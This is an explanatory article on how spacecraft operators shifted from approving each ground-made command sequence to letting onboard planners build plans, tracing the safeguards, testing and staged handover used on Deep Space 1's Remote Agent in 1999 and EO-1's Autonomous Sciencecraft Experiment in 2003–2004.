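# How spacecraft operators moved from approving each plan on the ground to letting spacecraft make their own

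## How spacecraft plans are made, approved and carried out

An uncrewed spacecraft works from a plan, which is a timed, ordered set of activities that stays within the spacecraft's limits on power, heat, pointing, memory and communication. For most of the history of spaceflight, people on the ground have written each plan, turned it into a command sequence (the low-level commands, usually set for fixed times, that carry out the plan) and checked the result before the spacecraft ran it. We call this plan-by-plan approval.

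A few missions have let spacecraft carry out plans without anyone on the ground approving the final version. These missions used an onboard planner, which is software on the spacecraft that builds or revises the plan. NASA's Deep Space 1 probe tried one out in 1999, the satellite Earth Observing-1 (EO-1) used one for more than a decade, and the Mars rover Perseverance has used one since October 2023. The operators had to decide beforehand what evidence they wanted, what limits to impose and which decisions to keep for themselves.

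### From request to downlink

The Mars rover Curiosity, which NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) has operated since 2012, is a well-documented example of the conventional cycle. Gaines, Doran and colleagues studied three of the rover's science campaigns and interviewed thirteen members of its team for *Productivity Challenges for Mars Rover Operations* (2016).

When the team wants the rover to drive on a particular sol (a Martian day, about 24 hours and 40 minutes), planning starts well ahead. Strategic planners set objectives for the coming weeks or months, and a second group turns about a week of them into a look-ahead plan that coordinates the instruments. The team on shift then receives a skeleton plan for the sol, with the main objectives, the communication windows, and guidelines on how much energy, time and data volume the activities may use. Scientists request specific observations,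 typically some before the drive and a set of images after it. If the requests do not fit, the team shrinks, postpones or drops them.

The planners place the remaining activities on a timeline and check for conflicts using tools that model the constraints on each activity. NASA's *A Day in the Life of a T-DOC* describes one planning day on Perseverance. The team may move an image to a time when its target is fully in the sun or fully in shadow. It checks that enough power will be left at the end of the day, and it arranges for the rover to send the data that people need for the next decision first.

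Engineers then translate the timeline into commands. A complex activity on Perseverance can require hundreds or thousands of lines of commands, according to *First 210 solar days of Mars 2020 Perseverance Robotic Operations* (Verma, Hartman and colleagues, 2022). The commands must obey the mission's flight rules, which are restrictions meant to prevent faults and unsafe behavior. The team validates the commands, reviews them in meetings and releases them for uplink, the transmission to the spacecraft. On Perseverance, the team locks the plan within about six hours of the day's first meeting.

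Curiosity receives its commands in a morning communication window. It carries them out and sends data back through orbiters in three to five further windows. Analysts on the ground use the data to confirm that the commands ran correctly and to judge the rover's health, and their findings feed into the next plan.

Other missions follow much the same steps at very different speeds. The team for Cassini, the Saturn orbiter, drafted a command sequence two years before the main mission and started the last round of updates about 20 weeks before execution (Castano, Rossi and colleagues, 2023, *Operating Deep Space Autonomous Spacecraft*).

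NASA's *Chapter 15*, part of an introduction to spaceflight, shows why so much checking is needed. It compares planned sequences, which have been through long debate, testing and simulation, with commands that controllers send in or near real time. A controller in a hurry can pick the wrong file from several with similar names, or send a file that contains an error. Some projects forbid controllers to type commands directly to the spacecraft, because one undetected typing error could cause trouble for the whole mission.

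### Late changes and margin

A plan that took this much work is hard to change late. A radio signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, so operators can't steer a rover by joystick. According to Verma and colleagues, they typically have at most one opportunity per sol to send commands. If the rover photographs something remarkable in the afternoon, the team can respond the next morning at the earliest.

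It often takes longer. Curiosity's planners can use only the data that reaches them before their shift begins, and the last relay pass that meets this deadline is called the "decisional pass". When the Martian day and the Earth working day are badly out of step, the end-of-day data arrives too late for the team to plan the following sol. The team instead plans the sol after that, and in the meantime allows the rover only activities that keep the late data useful for planning. This rules out driving away, so these "restricted sols" slow down a rover on the move.

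Distance is only part of the explanation. EO-1 orbited about 705 km above the Earth, where signal delay hardly matters. Yet Rabideau, Chien and colleagues wrote in *Mission Operations with Autonomy* that, under its original procedures, changing a sequence already on board was difficult and "typically not worth the risk".

Since the schedule cannot adapt, planners have to allow for what they cannot predict. A drive may take longer than predicted, or a motor may be colder than forecast and need more heating before it can move. Planners estimate high because an underestimate can drain the battery too far or leave a device too cold to use, whereas an overestimate only wastes time. On Curiosity, each block of activity includes margin and a cleanup step in case the block exceeds that margin.

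Parjan and Gaines, in *In OBP We Trust*, put the average under-run in the Curiosity campaigns at 28%. Under master/sub-master operations, the older way of running Mars rovers, a master sequence written on the ground fixes activities, naps and heating, so the rover can do little with the time and energy left over when an activity finishes early. Curiosity's staff told Gaines and colleagues that inaccurate resource models restricted their plans unnecessarily. They suggested, among other remedies, letting the rover insert activities by itself when it had resources to spare.

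### The layers on board and what each can stop

Spacecraft with an onboard planner have several layers of software that can each prevent an activity from running.

The planner works furthest ahead. If it can't fit an activity within the constraints, it can move the activity or leave it out of the plan. The executive, one level below, turns planned activities into commands, checks their preconditions and monitors the results. On EO-1, the executive compared each command with the satellite's current state immediately before sending it, because the plan was based on a prediction that might be out of date. It could also change the next part of the plan to avoid a hazard. Perseverance has a comparable component that can delay or veto an activity, after which the planner looks for a new slot.

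Fault protection is separate software that detects dangerous states and puts the spacecraft in a safe condition, whatever the plan contains. Its general-purpose response, "safing", ends the stored sequence and switches off non-essential equipment. Operators let spacecraft stop a plan in this way long before they let any spacecraft write one. JPL's *Fault Protection* (1995), a guide to good practice, names Voyager, Galileo, Magellan and Cassini as missions that used such software.

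They limited that power. Under JPL's guide, a spacecraft should respond to a fault itself only if people on the ground could not practically do so, or if the fault needs action within two weeks. Once a response has ended an ordinary sequence, the software should not restart that sequence. The exception is a critical event, such as entering orbit around a planet, when stopping could mean losing the mission. Fault protection must then ensure that the event is completed, and the spacecraft's safety comes second until it is over.

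The spacecraft then waits in safe mode. *Space segment operability* (2025), a standard from ECSS, defines this as a mode that keeps the spacecraft safe, and in permanent contact with the ground, for much longer than operators need to react. ECSS is the body through which the European Space Agency, national agencies and industry associations write common standards. The standard requires that operators on the ground control the recovery from safe mode. They must also be able to switch every autonomous function on or off individually, and in normal operation any function they switch off must stay off until they switch it back on. Operators therefore have the final say, but they can use it only when they are in contact with the spacecraft.

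None of these layers replaces a human reviewer. JPL's 1995 guide did not require fault protection to guard against operator errors or, usually, against software design errors. Fault protection will not stop a plan that wastes a day or points a camera at the wrong rock, because such a plan does not endanger the spacecraft. If people stop reviewing finished plans, they need another way to catch these errors.

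### Which decisions can move on board

"Letting the spacecraft plan" can mean several things, and the risks differ.

In the most limited form of onboard planning, people choose the activities and the software adjusts only when they start. It starts an activity earlier if the previous one finishes early, or later if a motor is still cold. Letting the software also choose the order gives planners more to specify. In a fixed sequence, planners ensure that images are taken after a drive by placing them after it. If the software can rearrange the activities, planners have to write down that the images depend on the drive, and they can easily forget a dependency that everyone took for granted.

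Software can also decide whether to run an optional activity. The second release of Perseverance's planning system was meant to use saved energy for such activities. People still prepare every activity, but they don't know in advance how many the rover will do.

A spacecraft has more autonomy when it can also choose new goals. A goal is a request such as "image this target", without the detailed commands that achieve it. On EO-1, image-analysis software could detect fresh lava in a picture of a volcano and send the planner a request for another picture. Nobody on the ground had requested the second picture, although people had chosen the targets to monitor and written the lava-detection software.

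A rover that picks its own path to a waypoint during a scheduled drive makes another kind of choice, about how to perform an activity. The rest of the plan can stay as people wrote it.

ECSS grades the autonomy of routine operations in four levels, which serve as a rough yardstick.

| Level | Description in the standard | What the spacecraft needs |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | "Mission execution under ground control; limited on-board capability for safety issues" | A live link to controllers, who command routine work as it happens; deferred commands serve only for safety |
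| E2 | "Execution of pre-planned, ground-defined, mission operations on-board" | An onboard scheduler that stores deferred commands |
| E3 | "Execution of adaptive mission operations on-board" | Operations that events can trigger, and onboard control procedures |
| E4 | "Execution of goal-oriented mission operations on-board" | Replanning toward goals |

A deferred command is one the spacecraft stores for release at a later time or position. ECSS (2008) had the same four levels but used the terms "time-tagged" and "time-based" commands.

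The conventional command sequence is at level E2. At E3, the spacecraft reacts to events with responses that people have prepared. EO-1, with its onboard planner, fits E4. Perseverance is harder to place because its software replans during the day, which goes beyond a prepared response, but it works from activities that people have specified in detail and does not create its own goals.

The ECSS levels grade what a spacecraft can do, but not whose approval it needs. *Spacecraft Autonomy Levels* (Baker and Phillips, 2025) proposes a scale from 0 to 5 that takes approval into account. At level 3, the spacecraft may act on its own plans for dealing with faults, but it must submit any plan for the mission itself to the ground for approval. At level 4, it carries out the mission plan and reports afterwards, so the ground no longer approves each plan. The scale has no separate level for a spacecraft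 that may choose when to carry out activities but not which ones.

### Approving the inputs instead of the plan

People who no longer approve the finished plan still approve what goes into it. Perseverance's operators send the rover a plan file that contains activities and constraints but no final schedule. For each activity, the file includes its priority, expected duration and power use, earliest and latest start times, cutoff time, and dependence on other activities (JPL, 2025).

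The reviewer of a sequence checks that one timeline is safe, but a plan file allows far too many timelines to inspect, so its reviewer has to be confident that any of them would be acceptable. That confidence depends on whether the constraints are complete and whether the planner will obey them. Whether the planner obeys them depends on the software, so part of the approval moves from the daily meeting to the test campaign before a software release. Parjan and Gaines write that rover operators need to trust the planner, and hold that thorough testing earns that trust.

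Castano and colleagues say the change "transfers aspects of command authority from the ground to the spacecraft". They propose that operators state their goals and priorities, simulate a range of possible outcomes, and revise the goals until the outcomes look right. This gives operators back something like a preview of the plan, though the preview is only as accurate as the simulations.

An onboard planner also makes it harder to review what the spacecraft did. With a fixed sequence, engineers can predict the spacecraft's state closely, and if the downlinked data match the prediction, that is good evidence that all went well. With an onboard planner, a small difference in temperature or battery charge can lead to a very different schedule that still correctly follows the operators' intent, so engineers have to work out both what the software did and why. The planner can also hide a weakening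 component. If the battery holds less charge than it used to, the software schedules around the loss and the activities may still succeed, so engineers have to look for the decline in data on the spacecraft's condition.

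## Deep Space 1 in 1999: the first trial of an onboard planner

NASA launched the probe Deep Space 1 (DS1) in October 1998 to test twelve new technologies in flight, so that later missions could adopt them at less risk. One was the Remote Agent, software that NASA's Ames Research Center and JPL had built to run a spacecraft. It controlled parts of DS1 twice during one week in May 1999. Operators gave it goals, it made plans to meet them, and the probe carried out those plans without approval from the ground.

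The developers originally intended the Remote Agent to have a larger role. After a successful prototype in 1995, it became part of DS1's main flight software. In March 1997, according to *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000), the project rebuilt that software on the Mars Pathfinder lander's code and reduced the agent to an experiment of at most six days. The whole effort cost about $8 million, including $3 million for the experiment.

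### From goals to commands

The agent had three main parts: a planner and scheduler, an executive, and a diagnosis program called Livingstone. All three worked from models of the probe's components and how they behaved together. The planner's model also contained the flight rules. Engineers wrote these down once, and every plan had to follow them.

Operators stored their goals in a file called the mission profile. For the DS1 experiment, they asked for an hour of navigation work each day and at most 12 hours of thrust from the ion engine. Markers divided the profile into planning horizons, which the planner handled one at a time. For each horizon, it received the goals up to the next marker and the executive's prediction of the probe's state at the start of the plan. A plan could reserve time for making the next one, so that the probe could go straight from one plan to the next. The planner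 took 50 to 90 minutes to make each plan on DS1's 20 MHz processor.

The planner started from the goals and added whatever the model required. DS1 found its position by photographing asteroids, so the planner got a list of asteroids to photograph from the navigation software. The camera had to point at its target, so the planner added a turn, using the attitude control software to find how long it would take. For thrusting, the plan had to keep the spacecraft pointed in a constant direction, have the engine in standby immediately before and after, and reserve 2,416 watts. When the planner could not continue, it undid an earlier choice and tried another. It could also reject low-priority goals that did not fit. A finished plan gave the executive 15 to 25 activities, whose start and end times could vary within limits.

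The executive broke each activity down into commands and sent them to the ordinary flight software. Livingstone tracked the commands and predicted what the sensors should show. If the readings differed, it searched for the most likely combination of faults that would explain them and proposed a repair, such as resetting a device. If no repair worked, the executive abandoned the plan, put the probe in a standby state and requested a new plan from the planner that allowed for the fault.

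### Scenarios, restrictions and the off switch

The developers designed two scenarios in mid-1997. In the first, which was to last 12 hours, people would generate the plan on the ground and send it to the probe, and only the executive and Livingstone would run on board. The ion engine would stay off. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues (1999), in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, call this scenario a confidence builder for the project. The second, with onboard planning and thrusting, was to last six days and would follow only if the first succeeded.

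In March 1999 the project decided that the agent should not switch the camera off, because of possible thermal effects, and limited thrusting to about 12 hours so that DS1 would stay on course for an asteroid flyby in July. The six-day scenario included about four days of thrusting and switched the camera off three times, so the developers replaced it with a two-day version. They had always planned to simulate a camera switch stuck in the "on" position, and they now left this simulated fault in place throughout, so the agent could never turn the camera off.

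The agent commanded only the ion engine, the camera, navigation, attitude control and some power switches. Its model allowed only orientations that kept the solar panels facing the sun.

Operators could shut the agent down with a single command, and so could the probe's fault protection. All messages between the agent and the rest of the flight software went through the RAX Manager, a small program within the flight software. On a stop command, this program cut off the agent's messages and then ended the agent. Nayak and colleagues say this helped convince the project that controllers could easily regain control of the spacecraft. The developers also set the agent to respond to faults slightly earlier than fault protection would. If the agent did not fix a fault quickly enough, fault protection would end the experiment and deal with the fault itself.

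The planner worried the spacecraft team more than the other two parts did, so the developers ran an identical planner on the ground, using live data from the probe, to predict what the onboard one would do. Operators did not approve the plans, but the developers gave them a file listing the agent's expected commands.

### What the tests covered

The team could test only a fraction of the plans that the agent might produce, and the best testbeds (ground copies or simulations of the spacecraft) were scarce and slow. On one of them the team managed only ten tests in four weeks. It therefore ran most tests on crude, fast simulators and kept the realistic ones for expected conditions and safety checks. Bernard and colleagues give these totals:

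| Testbed | What it consisted of | Speed relative to real time | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unix workstations | Developers' own simulators | 35 times | 269 planner tests, repeated for 6 releases |
| "Babybed" | Developers' own simulators, different processor | 7 times | More than 300, repeated for 6 releases |
| "Papabed" | Flight processor and the project's simulators | Real time | 10, run once |
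| "Hotbench" | Flight processor and spare flight hardware | Real time | 10, repeated for 2 releases |
| DS1 testbed | Flight processor and spare flight hardware | Real time | 2, on the final release |

With the off switch in place, the team thought the agent could harm the probe in only two ways, by using too much memory, processor time or downlink, or by issuing a bad command. To test for overuse, testers made the agent run a script that hogged those resources. To catch bad commands, engineers for each subsystem reviewed the commands from the expected scenarios, and software checked them against the flight rules. An ordinary sequence gets a similar review, but here the engineers were looking at examples of what the agent might do. Two dress rehearsals with the operations team followed, the second covering the whole two-day scenario.

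Nayak and colleagues report more than 800 bugs found and fixed in six months, whereas Bernard and colleagues list 580 problem reports over two years. Developers often fixed bugs without filing a report, which may explain some of the difference.

In January 1999 the team stopped fixing every bug it found. A board of senior members began voting on each proposed change, because a fix would alter software that had already been through several rounds of testing, and the team no longer had time to repeat them all. The board rejected 18 of 66 requests, including six of the last ten. It often preferred to fly with a known bug and arrange the scenario so that the bug would not matter.

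*Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner* (Smith, Feather and Muscettola, 2000) describes how the team tested the planner. The planner could fail by producing an incorrect plan or by finding no plan within the time limit. The testers described its inputs with 20 parameters, such as the start time, the length of a turn and the state of the camera, and picked a few values for each. One set of tests covered every permitted pair of values. A second set changed one value at a time from a case known to work, which made the cause of a failure easier to find. Software then checked whether each plan met a list of requirements that spacecraft engineers had reviewed in plain English. Running and analyzing 289 cases took about six work-weeks, mostly because people had to update the tests and work out why cases had failed.

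These two sets of tests found 88% of the known defects that led to a wrong plan or no plan, but only about half of those in the planner's interfaces and search engine. The 88% excludes defects that nobody found. Smith and colleagues admit that they had no objective measure of the planner's reliability and that testers had chosen the values largely by intuition.

Some of those choices were wrong. The tests assumed that turns took at most 20 minutes, but real ones could take over an hour. One defect appeared only with a particular combination of three values, which a test of pairs can miss. The change to the two-day scenario removed the slack between activities, so the planner had to search harder. Smith and colleagues write that the new scenario exposed no new bugs, but later in the same paper they say it caused new failures to find a plan. Both flight reports support the later statement.

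It was too late to redo the whole test program, so the team redesigned the scenario to avoid the troublesome combinations and then concentrated on whether the planner could cope if a fault forced it to replan at an awkward moment. The testers used their knowledge of the model to pick 25 moments at which the plan's structure would change, and ran 88 cases at or around them. They found two more bugs and calculated that the planner would fail at about 0.5% of possible start times. They accepted this risk and wrote a procedure for handling such a failure. The probe idled while it waited for a plan, and it could do so indefinitely without harm.

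### Two runs in one week

On May 6, 1999, DS1 went into safe mode after a problem unrelated to the agent. Recovery took about a week, and the project took back another week to prepare for the asteroid flyby, leaving one of the three weeks set aside for the agent. The project went straight to the two-day scenario and skipped the ground-made plan that the agent was supposed to fly first. Nayak and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the project already trusted the agent, but they had developed it, and the immediate reason for the decision was a lack of time.

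The run began on Monday, May 17. Almost at once, data from the probe showed the planner searching along a different path from the one it had taken in a ground test the day before, although conditions were supposedly the same. The file of asteroid targets on the probe differed from the copy on the ground, so the planner was solving a slightly different problem. The plan it produced was correct. Bernard and colleagues concede that they felt much the same discomfort at the time as critics of autonomy did.

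The run went well for most of a day. The agent replanned after the simulated camera fault, turned the probe toward the asteroids, took the pictures and started the ion engine. At about 7:00 on Tuesday morning, Pacific time, the team noticed that the agent had not commanded the engine to stop as expected. Telemetry showed that the agent was still running but had stopped executing its plan.

The probe was in no apparent danger, so the operators did not shut the agent down immediately. According to *Dr. Marc Rayman's Mission Log*, they first sent several commands to learn more about the agent's state, and avoided anything that might spoil the diagnosis. When the team ended the run, the agent had met about 70% of the experiment's objectives.

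By late afternoon the developers had traced the fault to the executive, which runs several threads, or strands of a program that take turns on the processor. One thread repeatedly checked for a new event and, if there was none, paused until the next one arrived. On Tuesday an event arrived after the check but before the pause, so the thread missed it and kept waiting. A second thread was waiting for a signal that only the first could send, so neither could continue. The check and the wait needed to be inside a "critical section", which is code that other threads cannot interrupt. The two threads had run thousands of times on the ground without the fault occurring.

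The developers quickly wrote a patch and designed a six-hour scenario to cover the remaining objectives. They tested both overnight in about ten hours. On Wednesday the project accepted the new scenario but rejected the patch, which it considered insufficiently tested. It judged that the fault was very unlikely to recur within six hours, and the developers prepared a procedure in case it did.

That judgment relied on the same ground tests that had failed to reveal the fault, so the estimate of the risk was less reliable than it seemed. But the fault had not endangered the probe, and the operators already knew they could recognize it and stop the agent. An untested patch could have introduced an error they did not know about.

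The second run, on Friday, May 21, also had a problem. While the agent was starting the ion engine, a message about the engine's state never reached it. This left the agent with incorrect information about the engine, and it stopped the startup. The developers had known that lost messages could cause trouble but had left a remedy out of the experiment. The mismatch proved harmless, and according to SpaceDaily's *Truckin With Hal In Deep Space*, the objectives did not depend on Friday's thrusting because the agent had already started the engine earlier in the week.

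After the second run, the agent had met 100% of its objectives, which were abilities to demonstrate, such as generating a plan on board, replanning after a failure and rejecting a goal that could not be met. JPL's *Autonomous Remote Agent* reports that it also responded correctly to all four simulated faults. Because the objectives only required the agent to demonstrate abilities, it could meet them all despite a software fault in each run, and its success is little evidence of how it would have performed over months.

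### An error that had turned up before

The planner, which had worried people most, showed no faults in flight. The fault on Tuesday was in the executive, and researchers at Ames had seen one like it two years earlier.

*Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* describes how Havelund, Lowry and colleagues used a model checker called SPIN to examine part of the executive in April and May 1997. A test runs a program once, with whatever timing happens to occur, whereas a model checker takes a simplified version of the program and works through every order in which its threads could take their steps. The researchers spent 12 person-weeks reducing about 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model, and then about a week checking it. They found five errors. Four of them depended on the timing of threads, and the agent's programmers said that testing would probably not have found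 them.

In one of the five errors, as in the flight fault, a thread checked for new events, found none, and missed one that arrived just before it went to sleep. The researchers suggested putting a critical section around the check and the wait. Programmers later made the same mistake when writing another part of the executive. Nobody ran the model checker on the new code, because the 1997 study was meant to evaluate the method, and the group was neither assigned nor staffed to check the whole agent.

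After the failure in flight, the agent's developers challenged the same group to see how long formal methods would take to find the fault. They handed over the executive's source code on the Friday of the second run, and the group searched it over the weekend without further contact with them. Some members read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines, and others built a model from those lines without being told where the suspected error was. By Sunday morning the checker had found the deadlock. The group already knew that the failure involved communication between the planner and the executive, and some members recognized the pattern from 1997. Still, the exercise shows that the method could have found the fault before the flight if someone had applied it to the right code.

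Because the agent was an experiment, it did not have to meet the testing standards for regular flight software. Its developers concentrated on the models of DS1 and tested the general-purpose programs underneath only as a side effect. Bernard and colleagues concluded that these programs needed thorough testing of their own, with formal methods where appropriate. They argued that the cost was reasonable because many missions could reuse the same programs.

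### Why DS1 did not keep using it

The project had reduced the agent to a six-day experiment in 1997, and by May 1999 it needed its staff for the asteroid flyby. Neither flight report says that the project considered keeping the agent on after the test, or that it rejected the agent because of the faults. JPL describes the bug as easy to correct for future uses, and counts its discovery as a benefit of a dedicated test mission.

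Using the planner for longer would have taken much more work. The developers had modeled only the subsystems and faults that the cruise scenario required. The planner was also too slow for any situation that needed a new plan within minutes.

The people who would have had to run the agent were not ready either. Bernard and colleagues call writing the mission profile a "black art" that only one or two members of the agent's team could perform. Each change to the models required another round of tests, which had kept the team from including late changes to the probe's operating procedures. The team also could not state precisely the limits within which the agent was sure to act correctly, which an operator who gives up approval of each plan would want to know. By early 2000 the developers had rewritten the planner and Livingstone in C++ and were working on tools that would let spacecraft engineers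 build the models themselves.

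## Earth Observing-1, 2003–2004: from uplinked plans to plans made onboard

The Deep Space 1 (DS1) project went straight from ground tests to a two-day run with the planner in charge. The team behind the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment (ASE), a software package for the satellite Earth Observing-1 (EO-1), instead moved one function on board at a time over almost 14 months, from March 2003 to May 2004. For the first seven months, all of the satellite's plans still came from the ground.

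NASA launched EO-1 in November 2000 to test new instruments for imaging land. The satellite kept working after completing its one-year main mission, and by 2004 it had made more than 5,000 observations against a target of 1,000. JPL's engineers had designed ASE for TechSat-21, an Air Force mission, and adapted it to EO-1 after that mission was cancelled.

EO-1 had met its goals, but the mission had cost more than $100 million and customers still paid for its images. JPL's *Space Technology 6 Technology Validation Report*, named after the NASA project that included ASE, says that losing the satellite because of ASE would have been a huge setback for onboard autonomy.

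### Planner, executive and flight software

ASE added two layers on top of EO-1's flight software, a planner called CASPER (Continuous Activity Scheduling Planning Execution and Replanning) and an executive called SCL (Spacecraft Command Language). Image-analysis programs looked for clouds, lava, floods and ice, and could send CASPER new goals.

DS1's planner built a plan up from its goals and undid choices that led nowhere. CASPER adds new requests to the existing plan even if the result breaks some constraints, and then repairs these violations, or "conflicts", one at a time. Tran, Chien and colleagues, in *Flight Software Issues in Onboard Automated Planning*, give an example in which the requested images need more memory than the recorder has:

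1. CASPER adds the new observations and finds the conflicts they cause.
2. It picks one conflict, in this case the overfull recorder.
3. It lists the repairs that suit this conflict, which are to free some memory, delete an observation or move one, and picks a move.
4. It chooses one of the observations that use the recorder.
5. It finds a start time that would resolve the conflict and moves the observation there.
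6. It returns to step 2 until no conflicts remain.

Rules of thumb guide each of CASPER's choices. To save memory, the team removed CASPER's code for backtracking and for improving a valid schedule. On EO-1, CASPER therefore stopped at the first plan without conflicts, which was not necessarily the best one.

Sherwood, Chien and colleagues report in *Operational Lessons Learned from the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment* that planning one observation took about eight minutes. To keep planning that fast, the team gave CASPER a simple model with only a handful of resources and many fixed durations. If a heater needed 30 to 60 seconds to warm a camera, for example, the model always allowed 60. These simplifications sped up planning but sometimes produced worse plans.

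CASPER kept checking the plan while the satellite carried it out. Instruments often recorded for several seconds longer than planned and filled more memory than CASPER had predicted. CASPER then updated the plan with the actual memory use and repaired any conflicts this caused later in the plan.

SCL expanded each activity into commands. Before sending a command, it checked conditions such as the radio's mode and the energy left in the battery. Afterwards it checked that the command had arrived and, later, that it had taken effect. SCL could delay a command if the satellite was not ready, and retry one that had failed.

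In flight, SCL made fewer checks than its designers had intended. Sherwood and colleagues report that the original, much larger set of checks delayed time-sensitive commands, so instruments turned on late and stayed on too long. The team reduced the set and, for some time-critical commands, left out several checks. JPL concedes that SCL then issued those commands much as an ordinary command sequence would.

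The flight software handled SCL's commands the same way it handled commands from the ground. Its fault protection could reject a dangerous command from any source and could put the satellite into safe mode. For example, it would abort a turn that pointed the instruments at the sun. EO-1's engineers had tested this software before ASE arrived, so its checks did not depend on ASE's model of the satellite.

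Some of SCL's checks did depend on that model, because the team generated them automatically from CASPER's constraints. Any mistake in those constraints would therefore have passed from the planner to the executive's checks. *Validating the Autonomous EO-1 Science Agent* (Cichy, Chien and colleagues, 2004) includes an example in which a comment requires an instrument cover to be open while the code requires it to be closed. The generated check contains the same contradiction, though the mismatch may be just a slip in the printed example.

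### What stayed under ground control

ASE ran on the processor of the satellite's data recorder. *Using Autonomy Flight Software to Improve Science Return on Earth Observing One* (Chien, Sherwood and colleagues, 2005) describes this as an added level of safety, since the main processor ran the satellite without ASE. The recorder's processor could execute about eight million instructions per second, and ASE could use roughly half of them. All of ASE's commands went through a single program, the flight software bridge. Operators could close the bridge to cut ASE off from the satellite, much as they could with the Remote Agent on DS1.

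ASE could command the satellite only during "schedule windows", periods cleared for it in advance. In the hours before a test, EO-1 generally followed an ordinary timed sequence to take images while CASPER and SCL idled in the background.

Software on the ground still calculated when EO-1 would pass over each target and where it would have to point, and operators uploaded the results as a table for CASPER. The ground team also still managed the momentum of the reaction wheels, the spinning wheels that turn the satellite. EO-1 had three of these wheels instead of four, which made the task too complex to include in CASPER's model.

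For each test, operators uplinked the ASE code several days ahead and CASPER's input file a few hours ahead. After the test, they reset the recorder's processor so that it restarted with its original software. In tests of cloud screening, the plan contained a dummy activity in place of deleting a cloudy image. The image reached the ground whether or not the software judged it cloudy, so scientists could check the judgment.

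People also had to upload the details of any follow-up image before the analysis ran, so the satellite could choose only from those options. Scientists would have liked to request images on the next five passes, or on every pass until an eruption ended. But the predicted time of a pass two weeks ahead could be off by a couple of seconds, and a typical image took only eight seconds.

The sources differ on how much this left for CASPER to decide. Sherwood and colleagues write that operators uplinked a high-level goal with a target location and a few instrument settings. JPL describes an input file that already listed the main activities, from turning the satellite to clearing the recorder. If JPL's description is right, CASPER mostly filled in the details of those activities, timed them and resolved conflicts during these tests.

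### Reviewing the model for hazards

An error in the model could make CASPER miss an image or, at worst, lead ASE to send an unsafe series of commands. For each new kind of activity, the ASE team went through EO-1's procedures and past reports to find the constraints. Hyperion, the instrument whose images ASE analyzed, risked overheating if it stayed on for more than 19 minutes. The limit for the Advanced Land Imager, the satellite's other main camera, was 60 minutes.

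The team then gave CASPER requests that EO-1 had already carried out, and compared its commands with those the ground team had sent. A difference in the order of two commands could mean that the model lacked a constraint. The team also played recorded data from the satellite back through ASE and looked for mismatches. These comparisons were possible because EO-1 had been in service for about three years. Finally, engineers and operators who knew the satellite from that period reviewed the model with the team.

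A separate safety review started from the possible damage. Specialists in each subsystem studied the commands ASE could issue and listed the ways they might harm the satellite. The team then looked for safeguards in the operating procedures, in CASPER, in SCL and in the flight software. Tran, Chien and colleagues (2005), in *Safe Agents in Space*, report that it put in place every safeguard that took a reasonable effort. They give two examples:

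| Safeguard in | Instrument overheats because it stays on too long | Instrument is exposed to the sun |
|---|---|---|
| Operating procedures | Check that an "off" command follows each "on" command in time | Check where the satellite points while covers are open |
| CASPER | Plan "on" and "off" together, within the time limit | Plan turns only while covers are closed |
| SCL | Switch the instrument off if it has been on too long | Refuse to start a turn while covers are open |
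| Flight software | Shut the instrument down if it has been on too long | Enter safe mode if covers are open and the satellite points near the sun |

### Which cases to test

Each simulated test case covered seven days of operations and had 38 parameters. Of these, 22 described the state of the satellite, such as whether an instrument cover was open, and 16 described the mission, such as the number of targets and the length of ground contacts.

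Even with only two values per parameter, one normal and one faulty, there are 2^38 combinations, or about 275 billion. At two hours per run, a single computer would have needed some 63 million years to try them all. (Cichy and colleagues put the number at 2^36, or about 68 billion, which is just as impractical.)

The testers instead picked five values for each parameter: a normal one, one at each end of the acceptable range, and two extremes. With 38 parameters, changing one at a time from the normal case, as DS1's testers had done, takes 4 × 38 + 1 = 153 cases.

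To find faults that depend on two parameters, testers need to try every combination of values for each pair of parameters. The 38 parameters form 38 × 37 / 2 = 703 pairs, and each pair has 5 × 5 = 25 combinations of values, which makes 17,575. Running a separate case for each combination was impractical but also unnecessary, because every case sets all 38 parameters and so covers 703 combinations at once. The team planned to use a method that DS1's testers had also used, which would bring the number of cases below 100.

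Testing values in pairs can miss a fault that appears only when three particular values occur together, as DS1's testers had found. The EO-1 team also ran cases with random values, drawn so that about 95% fell within the acceptable range. In another set of tests, the simulator varied the results of activities during the run or changed the satellite's state without warning.

The team had two months for testing and spent two-thirds of that time evaluating results and repeating earlier tests. The remaining time was enough for about 2,400 runs of the generated cases. Cichy and colleagues say the team decided early to concentrate on safety, because it could tolerate a missed image but not a damaged satellite.

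One program, the "safety monitor", looked only for dangerous commands. Its developers built it without using CASPER's or SCL's models, and it read the commands that ASE issued, so an error in the models could not stop it from detecting a violation. But it relied on constraints from the model and safety reviews, so it would have missed any hazard that the reviewers missed.

Before a new version could fly, it had to complete a set amount of simulated operation with no identified failure:

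| Testbed | Failure-free operation required | How realistic it was |
|---|---|---|
| Workstations | 1 year | Could test the models but not the timing |
| Single-board computers | 1 month | Ran the satellite's operating system |
| Flight testbeds | 1 week | Ran the flight software on the same type of processor |

The team could require a year of simulated operation on the workstations because tests there ran faster than real time. The flight testbeds were slower, and even they lacked real instruments, a radio transceiver and a data recorder, so the team had to simulate them.

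### The handover in stages

JPL's log of flight tests gives the order in which functions moved on board:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 22, 2003 | Cloud detection runs on board |
| May 23 | SCL runs on board and sends commands |
| July 21 to August 13 | EO-1 carries out four plans that software made on the ground |
| October 29 | CASPER plans on board for the first time, for a calibration of Hyperion and a downlink |
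| November 19 | CASPER's first attempt at an image fails |
| January 8 to 29, 2004 | CASPER plans five images and their downlinks |
| February 20 and 25 | Software on the ground picks targets from cloud forecasts, and CASPER plans the images |
| March 17 | The satellite analyzes an image and selects its next target from the result |
| May 14 | ASE completes its required tests |

In the July tests, CASPER made plans on the ground that included images, turns and communication passes, and operators uplinked them. The team could then check whether CASPER's plans worked on the real satellite before relying on CASPER to run onboard. DS1's developers had wanted a similar stage, but the project skipped it when time ran short.

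During the February flights, CASPER planned images on board, but operators on the ground still chose between targets. In March the satellite made that choice too. It photographed the Great Sand Dunes in Colorado, checked the image for clouds and switched to Port-au-Prince. Cichy and colleagues date the first such response to April, but JPL's more detailed log records a success on March 17.

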